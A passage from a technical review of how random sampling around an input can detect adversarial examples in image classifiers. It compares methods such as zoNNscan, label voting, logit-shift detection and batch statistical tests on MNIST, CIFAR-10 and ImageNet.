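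Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions for a share of 1.5%. A formula with one fitted constant predicted the radius well for both a linear classifier on MNIST and VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, using the same constant for both.

### The MNIST example

Jaouen and Le Merrer compared MNIST inputs using 10,000 samples each at radius $r = 0.025$. A sample's displacement towards a flat boundary then has a standard deviation of 0.0144. On average, one sample in 10,000 crosses a boundary 3.72 standard deviations away, at a distance $D$ of about 0.054.

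With normally distributed weights, an attacker can reach a boundary at $D = 0.5$ by changing each pixel by 0.022 in the right direction, which stays inside the cube. A random sample would have to land 35 standard deviations from the mean to cross it. The normal approximation is unreliable that far out, but a standard bound, $e^{-3D^2/(2r^2)}$, holds for any weights and puts the chance of crossing below $10^{-260}$. Taking more samples hardly helps, since ten billion would extend the distance at which one crossing is likely from 0.054 to only 0.092.

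A larger radius extends the range in proportion, as the table shows for a flat boundary, normally distributed weights and no clipping.

| MNIST, 784 pixels | $r = 0.025$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical L2 length of a random change | 0.40 | 4.8 |
| Farthest boundary that the cube reaches | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Distance at which 10,000 samples give one crossing | 0.054 | 0.64 |
| Expected crossings in 10,000 samples, $D = 0.5$ | 0 | 19 |
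| Expected crossings in 10,000 samples, $D = 1$ | 0 (outside the cube) | 0.00004 |

At $r = 0.3$, 19 in 10,000 samples cross a boundary at $D = 0.5$. Almost none cross one at $D = 1$, although it is still far inside the cube. At either radius, the farthest boundary the cube reaches is about 10 times as distant as the farthest one that 10,000 samples are likely to find. This ratio grows with the number of pixels, to about 21 for CIFAR-10 and 190 for an Inception-sized photograph.

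Clipping changes the numbers for real digits, because it rules out any change that would darken a black pixel. If four fifths of the pixels are black and the rest are grey, the cube at $r = 0.025$ reaches boundaries only up to about 0.34 away, so it misses the one at $D = 0.5$. It does reach a boundary at $D = 0.3$, but that boundary is still more than 30 standard deviations from a typical sample. Clipping also tints the background grey, which moves every sample in the same direction. If a network is sensitive to that shift, most samples may cross the boundary, or none may.

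### Why a small cube mostly repeats the confidence

zoNNscan uses probabilities, so it could in principle rise near a boundary even if no sample crosses. Whether it does depends on how much the classifier's output varies within the cube. Suppose that only two classes matter and that the gap between their logits shrinks steadily from its value at $x$ to 0 at the boundary. The gap at a random sample then differs from the gap at $x$ by a typical fraction of $r/(\sqrt{3}\,D)$. For $r = 0.025$ and $D = 0.5$ this is 2.9%.

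If the gap at $x$ is 4, the classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.982, and the normalised entropy with ten classes is 0.039. Typical samples have gaps between about 3.9 and 4.1 and entropies between 0.036 and 0.043. The average entropy over ten thousand samples is 0.039, the same as a single run of the classifier gives at $x$.

More samples can't correct this, because the exact average over the cube has the same problem. Normalised entropy never exceeds 1, so a region that takes up a fraction $p$ of the cube can't add more than $p$ to the index. A competing class with $10^{-260}$ of the volume therefore adds almost nothing, even when the index is computed exactly. So at small radii, differences in zoNNscan should mostly be differences in the classifier's ordinary confidence. One of the four inputs that Jaouen and Le Merrer trace from $r = 0$ fits this well. It is a 6 altered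 so that the network classifies it as a 0, and its index is already high before any sampling.

Sampling works when an input is almost on the boundary. At $D = 0.01$ and $r = 0.025$, about 24% of samples cross it. A minimum-norm attack can leave its output this close, while the original image may be far enough away that no samples cross. In the example above, the ordinary confidence would also be low, since the logit gap at $D = 0.01$ would be only 0.08. If the logits were a hundred times as steep, the gap would be 8 and the confidence above 0.999, but 24% of the samples would still get another label. Counting labels therefore adds the most to ordinary confidence when a classifier is overconfident right up to its boundary.

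### Curved boundaries

Real boundaries bend, and the effect on random samples depends on which way. A random change has a typical L2 length of $s = r\sqrt{n/3}$, nearly all of it sideways, parallel to the boundary. If the competing class fills a large ball of radius $R$, the ball's surface curves away from the sample by about $s^2/(2R)$. A sample then has to travel that much further:

$$D_{\text{eff}} \approx D + \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

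For MNIST at $r = 0.025$, if the competing class occupies a ball-shaped pocket of radius $R = 1$, the curvature adds about 0.08 to the distance a sample must move toward the boundary. 10,000 samples would then miss even a competing class just 0.01 away. If the input is in the pocket instead, the curvature subtracts about 0.08, and with the boundary 0.05 away, about 99% of the samples leave the pocket. This might be why Cao and Gong found mostly the original label around their adversarial digits.

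The added term grows with the square of $r$, so a flat approximation that is accurate at a small radius can fail at a larger one. At $r = 0.3$, a ball of radius 20 more than doubles the effective distance of a boundary at $D = 0.5$.

Both theoretical papers need conditions that keep this term small. For a single random direction, Fawzi and colleagues require that a ball of radius at least $5nD$ (about $3{,}900D$ for MNIST) fits against the boundary on either side. They couldn't measure curvature in the full space, so they looked at two-dimensional slices. Franceschi and colleagues require the boundary to stay between two parallel planes, at distances $(1-\gamma)D$ and $(1+\gamma)D$ from the input, and their bounds loosen by the same factors. But the planes have to enclose the boundary as far out as the noise reaches, which is many times $D$.

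These conditions are strict, but random samples can behave as if a boundary were flat even when it curves in a few directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues review evidence that networks' decision boundaries curve strongly in a few directions and very little in most others. Random changes spread over all directions, so the few curved ones have little effect. If the boundary above curved with a radius of 1 in only 10 of the 784 directions, the added term would be 0.001 instead of 0.08.

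### Evidence from real networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the flat model directly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, a flat boundary that a share $\mu$ of samples crosses must be at a distance of

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

On CIFAR-10, a 1% error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ implies an error only 0.23 from the original image, though the noisy images are about 5.5 away. To test this prediction, the noise level that gave a 1% error rate was found for each test image, and the predicted distance was compared with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD attack could find. The two distances were close for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The largest deviations were for a network trained on adversarial inputs, whose boundary was farther away than the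 formula implies.

The crossing rate of random samples can be used to estimate the distance to a boundary, provided the noise is strong enough to produce some crossings. For a flat boundary at $D = 0.5$ on MNIST, a 1% crossing rate requires a cube with $r = 0.37$. The random changes then have a typical length of 6, so the estimate depends on the boundary staying nearly flat over a distance twelve times $D$. The class found by random sampling also may not be the nearest one. For one picture of a panda, Ford and colleagues found that 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", and an attack reached that class at a distance of 0.189. Another attack, which could target any class, reached "indri" at a distance of 0.024.

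Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, looked at rarer crossings. They prove that if samples come uniformly from an L2 ball of radius $\rho$ around the input, the chance of crossing a flat boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{D^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a fixed ratio of $D$ to $\rho$, this falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They then trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, attacked the test images, and applied 2,000 random changes to each image on which the attack succeeded. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the attack's own, at least one altered the label for only 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two large ImageNet networks, it was below 3% even at ten times the length.

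The broad pattern supports the theory, but the 41% is far too high for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. At that distance, at most one sample in ten million should cross the boundary, so 2,000 samples should have succeeded for about one image in 5,000. One explanation is that the attack overestimated $D$. It measured the shortest successful change along one direction, and if the true shortest change were 1.6 times smaller, the flat model would give roughly 40%. Curvature towards the image would also raise the rate. Random samples may therefore find more on real networks than the MNIST calculation suggests. The close agreement that Ford and Franceschi and their co-authors report is for crossing rates of 1% to 1.5%, so it is weak evidence about much rarer crossings.

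### What zero crossings show

If none of $k$ samples crosses the boundary, the crossing probability $p$ may still be above 0. The chance of seeing no crossings is $(1-p)^k$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/k$. So if none of 10,000 samples crosses, $p$ is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. For a flat boundary and $r = 0.025$, this rules out distances below about 0.050, but the boundary could still be 0.06 or 6 away.

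A stronger guarantee takes more samples. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) also gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the others that holds for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the noise. At 95% confidence, its formula requires about $8/\epsilon$ samples. Estimating a small $p$ with a relative error of 10%, instead of just bounding it, takes about 100 crossings and therefore about $100/p$ samples, or ten million if $p$ is $10^{-5}$.

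### Estimating rare crossings

Engineers who study rare failures, such as the collapse of a structure, have methods that need far fewer samples. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied one of them, multilevel splitting, to classifiers. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw $N$ samples from the neighbourhood. Score each by its highest competing logit minus the logit of the original class, so that a score of 0 or more means a crossing.
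2. Find the level that the best tenth of the samples reach. Discard the others, and duplicate the survivors until there are $N$ again.
3. Move every copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the neighbourhood or takes the score below the level. This spreads the copies out.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

Each level multiplies the probability by 0.1. If it takes $K$ levels to get near the boundary and a share $q$ of the last samples cross it, the estimate is $0.1^K q$. Ten levels are enough to estimate a probability of about $10^{-10}$.

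On a small network that predicts car collisions, ten billion plain random samples included no violations for 8 of the 172 safety properties that can fail. Splitting found violations of all 172, using 10,000 samples per level. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates from splitting matched those from plain sampling wherever crossings were common enough to compare the two.

Scanning a single input with this method takes a lot of computation. The most accurate MNIST setting used 1,000 moves per sample, which is ten million runs of the classifier at each level. The boundary at $D = 0.5$ and $r = 0.025$ would take about 260 levels, or 2.6 billion runs. In one MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, as zero. With that cutoff, the method would indicate that no boundary was there.

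They also point out that against a real adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. Conversely, Scher and Trügler (2022) argue in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that the distance to the nearest label change is a poor guide to whether accidental noise will change the label. A low crossing rate therefore suggests that sensor noise will rarely change the label, but it is almost no evidence of robustness to attacks.

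*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the score that guides the samples. It sets the levels by closeness to known failures in a learned representation of the images, so it needs examples of failures to begin with. On 100 MNIST images, the average error of the estimated probability was about 0.00001, against 0.0057 for an older splitting method. But the average crossing rate was 0.004, which 25,000 plain samples would estimate with a relative error of 10%. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate the method is for crossings that plain sampling would miss.

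Importance sampling is an alternative to splitting. It draws samples mainly from places where failures are likely, and weights each one to correct for the bias. Those places can be hard to find. When *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried this on an MNIST network with Gaussian noise, the search took a week to find the first 100 of a huge number of points to sample around. Newer methods in reliability engineering learn where to sample as they go. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such learning with splitting, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses generative neural networks for systems that can fail in several separate ways. Both papers deal with engineering systems rather than image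 classifiers.

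## Tests of sampling around adversarial inputs

Between 2017 and 2019, four research groups sampled points around adversarial images and compared the results with those for standard images. They used different scores and disagreed about which attacks are easy to detect. In all the tests below, the attack targets only the classifier, not the detector. This is the easy case for a defender, so a score that fails here is unlikely to work against a better-informed attacker.

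### The zoNNscan experiment

Jaouen and Le Merrer took 500 MNIST test images and used FGSM to make an adversarial version of each, separately for three example networks from the Keras library: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (IRNN). They then computed zoNNscan, the average normalised entropy in a cube around an image, for every image at $r = 0.025$.

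| Network | Mean score, test images | Mean score, FGSM images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CNN | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| IRNN | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The adversarial images score higher than the standard images on all three networks. The averages for standard images seem stable, since a larger set of 1,000 test images gave 0.37, 0.35 and 0.24.

To rule out chance, Jaouen and Le Merrer applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a detector, this is the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any threshold. The test gave $p < 0.001$ for each network, but with 500 images in each group, this requires a gap of only

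$$1.95\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500}+\tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 0.12$$

A detector that catches 32% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 20% of standard ones would pass the test. If the gap between these two rates never exceeds 12 points, the AUROC is at most 0.62. The test also assumes two independent samples, but both groups here come from the same 500 pictures.

The means are better evidence than the p-values. For a score between 0 and 1, the difference between the two means equals the gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate, averaged over all thresholds. Some threshold must give a gap at least as large as that average, so the best gap is at least 55 percentage points for the MLP, 62 for the CNN and 29 for the IRNN.

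For the CNN, this could mean 62% detection with no false alarms, or 100% detection with 38% false alarms. Jaouen and Le Merrer report no detection rates, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector must catch at least 92% of the CNN's adversarial images, because their average is 0.96. But standard images average 0.35, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 69%.

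The scores are also strangely high for a measure of closeness to a boundary. A tie between two of ten classes has a normalised entropy of 0.30, and a tie between nine of them has 0.95. At 0.96, no class can have a probability above about 0.25. So the CNN's output was close to uniform across the digits, both at the typical adversarial image and around it, which means the image wasn't on the border between just two digits.

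FGSM images don't always have this effect. Those that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' network got an average confidence of 97.6%, so their average normalised entropy was at most about 0.07. On that network, the FGSM images would probably have scored lower than the standard images did here. The high scores here may therefore be due to the three Keras networks or to the size of the FGSM change. Jaouen and Le Merrer don't give that size for the 500 images, but in their single MNIST illustration it was 0.2 per pixel, eight times the radius of the cube.

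The most important missing comparison is with the entropy of the classifier's ordinary output, which takes one run instead of 10,000. At $r = 0.025$ the two should be nearly equal, because the samples barely move towards any boundary. If so, the experiment shows that these networks give uncertain outputs on FGSM images, and the sampling adds almost nothing.

A second useful control would be to add random noise of the same size as the FGSM change. FGSM alters the whole image, including the black background, and a network's uncertainty may be high for any digit on a speckled background, whether or not the speckles are adversarial.

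The abstract of the version Jaouen and Le Merrer published in 2021 no longer mentions adversarial inputs. It identifies corner cases as the problem of interest and lists three applications, down from four in the 2018 abstract.

### Counting changed labels

Cao and Gong's region-based classifier took the majority vote over 1,000 samples from a cube around each picture. The cube's radius was 0.3 on MNIST, twelve times what Jaouen and Le Merrer used, and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. On the test images, the vote matched the accuracy of a single run, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

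Cao and Gong attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The attacks worked on the ordinary classifier, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack fooled it every time. With that attack, the vote among sampled points went to the attacker's class for 0.2% of the images on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

Cao and Gong wanted a better classifier, but their figures can also be read as a test of a detector that flags an image whenever the vote differs from the ordinary prediction. If an attack fooled the ordinary classifier but its wrong label lost the vote, the detector would flag the image, which gives a detection rate of 99.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. When the vote and the ordinary prediction differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the false-alarm rate on standard MNIST images is at most $0.6\% + 0.6\% = 1.2\%$. The same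 argument gives a much looser limit of 19.8% on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues tested a label-based detector directly. They made 500 attempts to create an adversarial image with each attack, and flagged images whose label change rate exceeded a threshold just above the average for standard images. The table compares their results with the rates implied by Cao and Gong's figures. The JSMA attack changes as few pixels as possible, but changes those a lot.

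| | Vote, MNIST | Vote, CIFAR-10 | Label change rate, MNIST | Label change rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner detected | 99.8% | 97% | 94–97% | 55–57% |
| FGSM detected | 71% | 31% | 62–81% | 70–73% |
| FGSM in small steps detected | 99.9% | 71% | – | – |
| JSMA detected | 47% | 22% | 91–95% | 75–77% |
| False alarms | at most 1.2% | at most 19.8% | 2–4% | about 2% |

The ranges for the label change rate come from four threshold settings. The FGSM figures for the vote cover only the images that fooled the ordinary classifier, which were 38% of attempts on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

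Cao and Gong's results fit the idea that this kind of detector works when the attack stops just past the boundary. They searched for the smallest perturbation size at which FGSM worked, but FGSM moves in a single straight step, so it still needed larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the average L-infinity change was 0.024 for FGSM and 0.007 for the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner. On that dataset, the vote caught 31% of the successful FGSM images, compared with 97% for Carlini-Wagner.

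They also raised $\kappa$, the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner attack must win, and this change alone cut the detection rate from 99.8% at $\kappa = 0$ to 0%. On MNIST, a margin of about 20 was enough to beat the vote every time, with changes to the images 70% larger than at $\kappa = 0$. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be twice as large. Some of the altered digits no longer looked like the originals to a person, so the true success rate on MNIST is somewhat lower.

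The success rates for targeted attacks also make the vote look safer than it is. If an attacker tries to turn an "8" into a "3" and the vote goes to "5", the attack counts as a failure, even though the vote is wrong. Cao and Gong's untargeted attacks count any wrong vote as a success and keep the best of nine attempts. By this standard, Carlini-Wagner L2 succeeded on 19% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and FGSM succeeded on 80% and 100%. This matters less for the detector, because a vote for a different wrong class still raises an alarm.

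On MNIST, the vote went against the attacker's class 99.8% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the vote should be close to a coin toss, because an image just past the boundary would have about half of its cube on each side. The lopsided result fits the earlier suggestion that the attacker's class fills only a small pocket, though the grey tint from clipping may also contribute.

Wang and colleagues made much smaller changes to their MNIST images. At their smallest step size, 0.13% of the copies of standard images changed label, compared with averages of 4.9% for FGSM images and 10.4% for Carlini-Wagner images. The adversarial rates are roughly 40 to 80 times as high, but about 90% to 95% of the adversarial copies still kept the wrong label, so a majority vote over them would usually have returned that label. The detector worked because its threshold for the rate of label changes was only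 0.2% to 0.3%.

The contrast was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The average for standard images may have been as high as 24%, and Wang and colleagues used that figure to set the threshold. The average for Carlini-Wagner images was 54%, but many individual images must have been below 24%, because the detector missed more than four in ten. It did better on FGSM images, but Cao and Gong's figures imply the opposite. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of change, and either difference could explain the reversal.

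Wang and colleagues' reported averages also conflict with their description of the sequential test. In one MNIST setting, the test compares rates of 0.0017 and 0.0051. Each label change then triples the likelihood ratio, which must reach 19 before the test flags an image, so flagging takes at least three changes. They report an average of 1.9 for the Carlini-Wagner and JSMA images. Clearing an image takes more than 860 copies without a change, but the reported average for standard images is 58. The detection rates may still be accurate, but the procedure that produced them must have differed from the one described, so the stated error bound doesn't apply to them.

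### Measuring the shift in the logits

A small amount of noise rarely changes a label and barely affects the average entropy. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, get more out of it by measuring how far noise moves the logits from their ordinary values. Suppose the classifier predicts class $a$ for an image $x$, and let $b$ be some other class. With $z_a$ and $z_b$ for the logits and $\eta$ for the noise, they compute

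$$g_{ab}(x,\eta) = \big[z_b(x+\eta)-z_a(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_b(x)-z_a(x)\big]$$

This is the amount by which $b$ gains on $a$ when noise is added. The detector works as follows:

1. On ordinary training images of class $a$, find the mean $\mu_{ab}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ab}$ of $g_{ab}$. Some pairs of classes, such as cat and dog, naturally gain on each other more than others do.
2. For a new image with predicted class $a$, average $(g_{ab}-\mu_{ab})/\sigma_{ab}$ over many draws of noise, for every other class $b$.
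3. Flag the image if any of these averages is above the threshold for its pair of classes. The thresholds keep the false-alarm rate at around 1%.

For example, suppose someone has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier gives "dog" a logit of 9 and "cat" 5. With noise, the averages become 7 and 6.5. The predicted class is still "dog", so counting labels might not detect the change, but "cat" has gained 3.5 relative to "dog". If it gains only 0.5 on average in real pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the score is 5 standard deviations. The class whose gain is furthest above its average is also a good guess at what the picture shows.

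Roth and colleagues tested their detector against PGD attacks, using the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeded, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of the adversarial images with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. On two simpler CIFAR-10 networks, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, with false-alarm rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught between 99.6% and 99.9%, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The results were almost the same whether PGD ran for 10 steps or 1,000.

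These are the best results for single images in any of the tests described here. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the detector for the wide residual network gives about two false alarms for each true one, few enough for a person to check.

The detector relies on adversarial changes being fragile. An attack finds a specific pattern of pixel changes, and random noise partly undoes its effect, so the original class recovers some probability. Roth and colleagues found that this recovery was usually too small to restore the original label. With Cao and Gong's minimum-norm images, by contrast, the vote usually moved away from the attacker's class. PGD keeps raising the loss after it crosses the boundary, so its images can keep their wrong label under noise even as their logits shift back toward the original class.

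Roth and colleagues found that the adversarial images were on average slightly farther from the nearest boundary than the originals, so closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the result.

Roth and colleagues also found that their detector caught an attack less often when they weakened it by lowering its budget or randomly discarding part of the change, though the weakened attack also fooled the classifier less often. In contrast, larger changes were harder to detect with Cao and Gong's vote. An attacker who can choose the size of the change would therefore need a different size to get past each method.

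The detector was a little weaker on attacks other than the one used to set it up. On one of the simpler CIFAR-10 networks, it caught 96.1% of PGD images made under an L2 limit, with 1.0% false alarms. It caught 91.6% of images from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, with 4.8% false alarms. Roth and colleagues calibrated the detector on L-infinity changes and write that they could probably improve the Carlini-Wagner figures by calibrating on L2 changes. The test therefore isn't entirely independent of the attack, though they describe it that way because it doesn't train on adversarial images.

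For comparison, the paper cites published results for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught every Carlini-Wagner L2 image but only 55% of PGD images, with fewer than 5% false alarms in both cases. On ImageNet, it caught 64% of PGD images. The results come from different networks, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 55% and more than 90% is large. Feature squeezing seems to share the majority vote's limitation of working best when the adversarial change is as small as possible.

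### Entropy under a sliding mask

Some newer sampling-based detectors closely resemble zoNNscan. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across a CIFAR-10 picture, run the classifier at each position, and average the entropies of the outputs. They call this average Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy. It has the same form as zoNNscan but uses masked copies instead of random ones and base-2 logarithms, so with ten classes it ranges from 0 to 3.32.

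Unlike Jaouen and Le Merrer, they report how well the score works as a detector. They give recall (the detection rate) and accuracy on equal numbers of adversarial and clean pictures, which together determine the false-alarm rate. The table has the figures for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy, using a mask of 7 by 7 pixels. DeepFool is another minimum-norm attack, and BIM is FGSM applied in small steps.

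| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack separately, which a defender could do only by knowing the attack in advance. Even with this advantage, the false-alarm rates for FGSM, PGD and BIM are far too high for most uses. Six years earlier, the method of Roth and colleagues detected more than 93% of PGD inputs on each CIFAR-10 network they tested, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.4%.

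The attacks rank as expected if the score depends mainly on the classifier's confidence. DeepFool stops at a near-tie between classes, where entropy is high, whereas BIM and PGD can leave the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it normally is in the right one. Li and colleagues also observe that BIM and PGD images have entropies much like those of clean images. They interpret this as greater stability under masking, but high confidence alone would produce the same pattern.

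Mask size had little effect on accuracy, which is another hint that the masking itself isn't responsible for most of the signal. A 3 by 3 mask covers less than 1% of the picture, and a 9 by 9 mask, with nine times the area, covers about 8%. Switching from the smaller mask to the larger one changed the accuracy from 84% to 83.5% for FGSM and from 71% to 74.5% for PGD, and left it at 60.5% for BIM. Li and colleagues could have settled the question by comparing their method with the entropy of the unmasked picture, but they compared it only with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images to make it more robust.

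That comparison is misleading because guessing scores differently on the two tasks. The detector's 76% accuracy on PGD and clean images is for a choice between two answers, adversarial or not, so guessing would get 50%. The adversarially trained classifiers' success rate of about 47% on PGD images is for a choice among ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

The detector also depends on the network's accuracy. With a ResNet-18 of only 80.8% accuracy, the false-alarm rate for PGD rose from 23% to 57%, while the detection rate rose from 75% to 81%. A less accurate network makes less confident predictions on clean images too, so their entropies overlap more with those of adversarial images.

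### Testing batches of inputs

Another way to strengthen a weak signal is to combine many inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of 10 to 50 queries comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which images are responsible. The defender could then slow down the sender or run a more compute-intensive check on each image.

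USAD combines two statistics computed from the classifier's features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the features are in the batch and in the reference set. It needs only one run of the classifier per image, with no sampling around the image. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy samples around each image by adding Gaussian noise to it several times. It then computes a covariance matrix that describes how the features vary under the noise, and compares the matrices in the batch with those in the reference set.

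A permutation test sets the threshold for flagging a batch. It pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pooled images at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones. When the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, this limits false alarms to 5%, whatever that distribution is.

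Zhou and colleagues confirmed on a toy classifier that the covariance statistic responds to boundaries. When they moved the queries from 0.5 to 0.02 away from a straight boundary and kept their spread fixed, the covariance statistic rose from 0 to 1.64, while the variance statistic didn't change. On CIFAR-10 attacks with a budget of 1/255, the covariance statistic was most effective against FGSM, whose images also lay closest to a boundary in feature space.

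The statistic that samples around the images was weaker than the variance statistic. For batches of ten PGD images with a budget of 4/255, it detected 49% of batches, whereas the variance statistic detected all of them. The sampling statistic needed about 40 images per batch to match the variance statistic. The difference is larger when only some of the images in a batch are adversarial, as the following detection rates for batches of 50 show.

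| Share of adversarial images | Covariance under noise | Variance of features | USAD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% (false alarms) | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

When ten of 50 images were adversarial, sampling around the images was hardly better than chance, and including it in the combined test cut the detection rate from 78% to 35%. At the smallest perturbation limit, 1/255, the combined test did slightly better than variance alone, at 80% compared with 77%. The covariance statistic is more useful against attackers who know the detector.

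Detection gets worse as adversarial images become rarer. With PGD at 8/255 and one adversarial image in ten, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At one in fifty, it detected at most about 11% of batches, even with 1,000 images in each. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times as much data. The reference set has to grow too, but they kept it at 100 images in this experiment.

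An alarm also doesn't prove that an attack took place, because harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger one. When Zhou and colleagues drew the queries from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs in the same ten classes, the covariance statistic flagged 7.8% of the batches and the variance statistic 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. With the thresholds raised until only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, the statistics still detected more than 99% of the all-PGD batches, but the defender needs examples of the harmless change beforehand to set those thresholds.

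## Measured distances to the boundary and the classes on its other side

Researchers can search directly for a decision boundary, instead of relying on random samples to cross it, to test whether adversarial inputs lie closer to it than standard inputs do or have more competing classes around them. The answer depends on the attack, and the adversarial images closest to a boundary usually have fewer classes around them than standard images.

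### Searching outward from an image

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, searched for the boundary in many directions around each image:

1. Draw random directions at right angles to one another. For a CIFAR-10 picture they used 1,000. For an MNIST digit they used 784, the most the space allows, and followed each one both ways, which makes 1,568.
2. Move along each direction in equal steps, running the classifier at every step.
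3. Stop when the predicted class changes, and record the distance and the new class.

The steps were fairly coarse. They were 0.56 on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10 when converted to L2 distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the CIFAR-10 pictures by only 0.18 on average, less than half a step. So for many adversarial images, the search can show that the boundary is less than one step away, but not how much less. Random directions also usually miss the nearest point of the boundary, so the search gives little information about it.

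He and colleagues summarise the recorded classes with a measure called adjacent-class purity. Let $a_c$ be the share of directions in which the first new class is $c$, and sort these shares from largest to smallest. The purity of the top $k$ classes is the sum of the $k$ largest:

$$P_k = a_{(1)} + a_{(2)} + \dots + a_{(k)}$$

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "horse", and of 1,000 directions, 900 lead to "deer", 60 to "dog" and 40 to "cat". Then $P_1$ is 0.90, $P_2$ is 0.96 and $P_3$ is 1. If the directions instead split 400, 300, 200 and 100 among four classes, $P_1$ is 0.40. High purity means that one class dominates the surroundings. Unlike Boundary Status, purity ignores distance, so a class counts the same whether the search reaches it at the first step or the fiftieth.

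### What surrounds a minimum-norm image

He and colleagues compared standard images with three kinds of adversarial image. Two came from familiar attacks, Carlini-Wagner L2 at $\kappa = 0$ and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The third came from their own attack, OptMargin, which looks for a small change that still fools the classifier when random noise is added.

A small step in nearly every direction from a typical Carlini-Wagner image restored the original class. Like the lopsided votes in Cao and Gong's test, this suggests that minimum-norm attacks produce images in small pockets of the wrong class.

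These images also had the highest purity. Standard images had more varied surroundings, especially on MNIST. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a few classes dominated the surroundings of standard images too.

Which image has more competing classes nearby therefore depends on the radius of the neighbourhood. In a neighbourhood too small to reach the standard image's boundary, the adversarial image has one competing class and the standard image has none. In a larger neighbourhood, the standard image may have several, while the adversarial image still has almost none besides its original class. A detector that flags images with many competing classes could then rate the standard image as more suspicious than the adversarial one.

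The FGSM and OptMargin images were harder to tell apart from standard ones. Their purity was much closer to that of standard images. Both kinds were still less robust to random changes than standard images overall, but on MNIST no threshold on the minimum or median distance separated the OptMargin images from the standard ones.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the MNIST measurements by He and colleagues, who clipped any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping changes the direction of a step. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped directions were still at right angles, and most of the angles were much smaller. All the steps share a grey tint from clipping, so the 1,568 directions explore less of the space than the same number of perpendicular directions would.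 This may inflate purity, though it affects both standard and adversarial digits.

### A classifier trained on distances and purity

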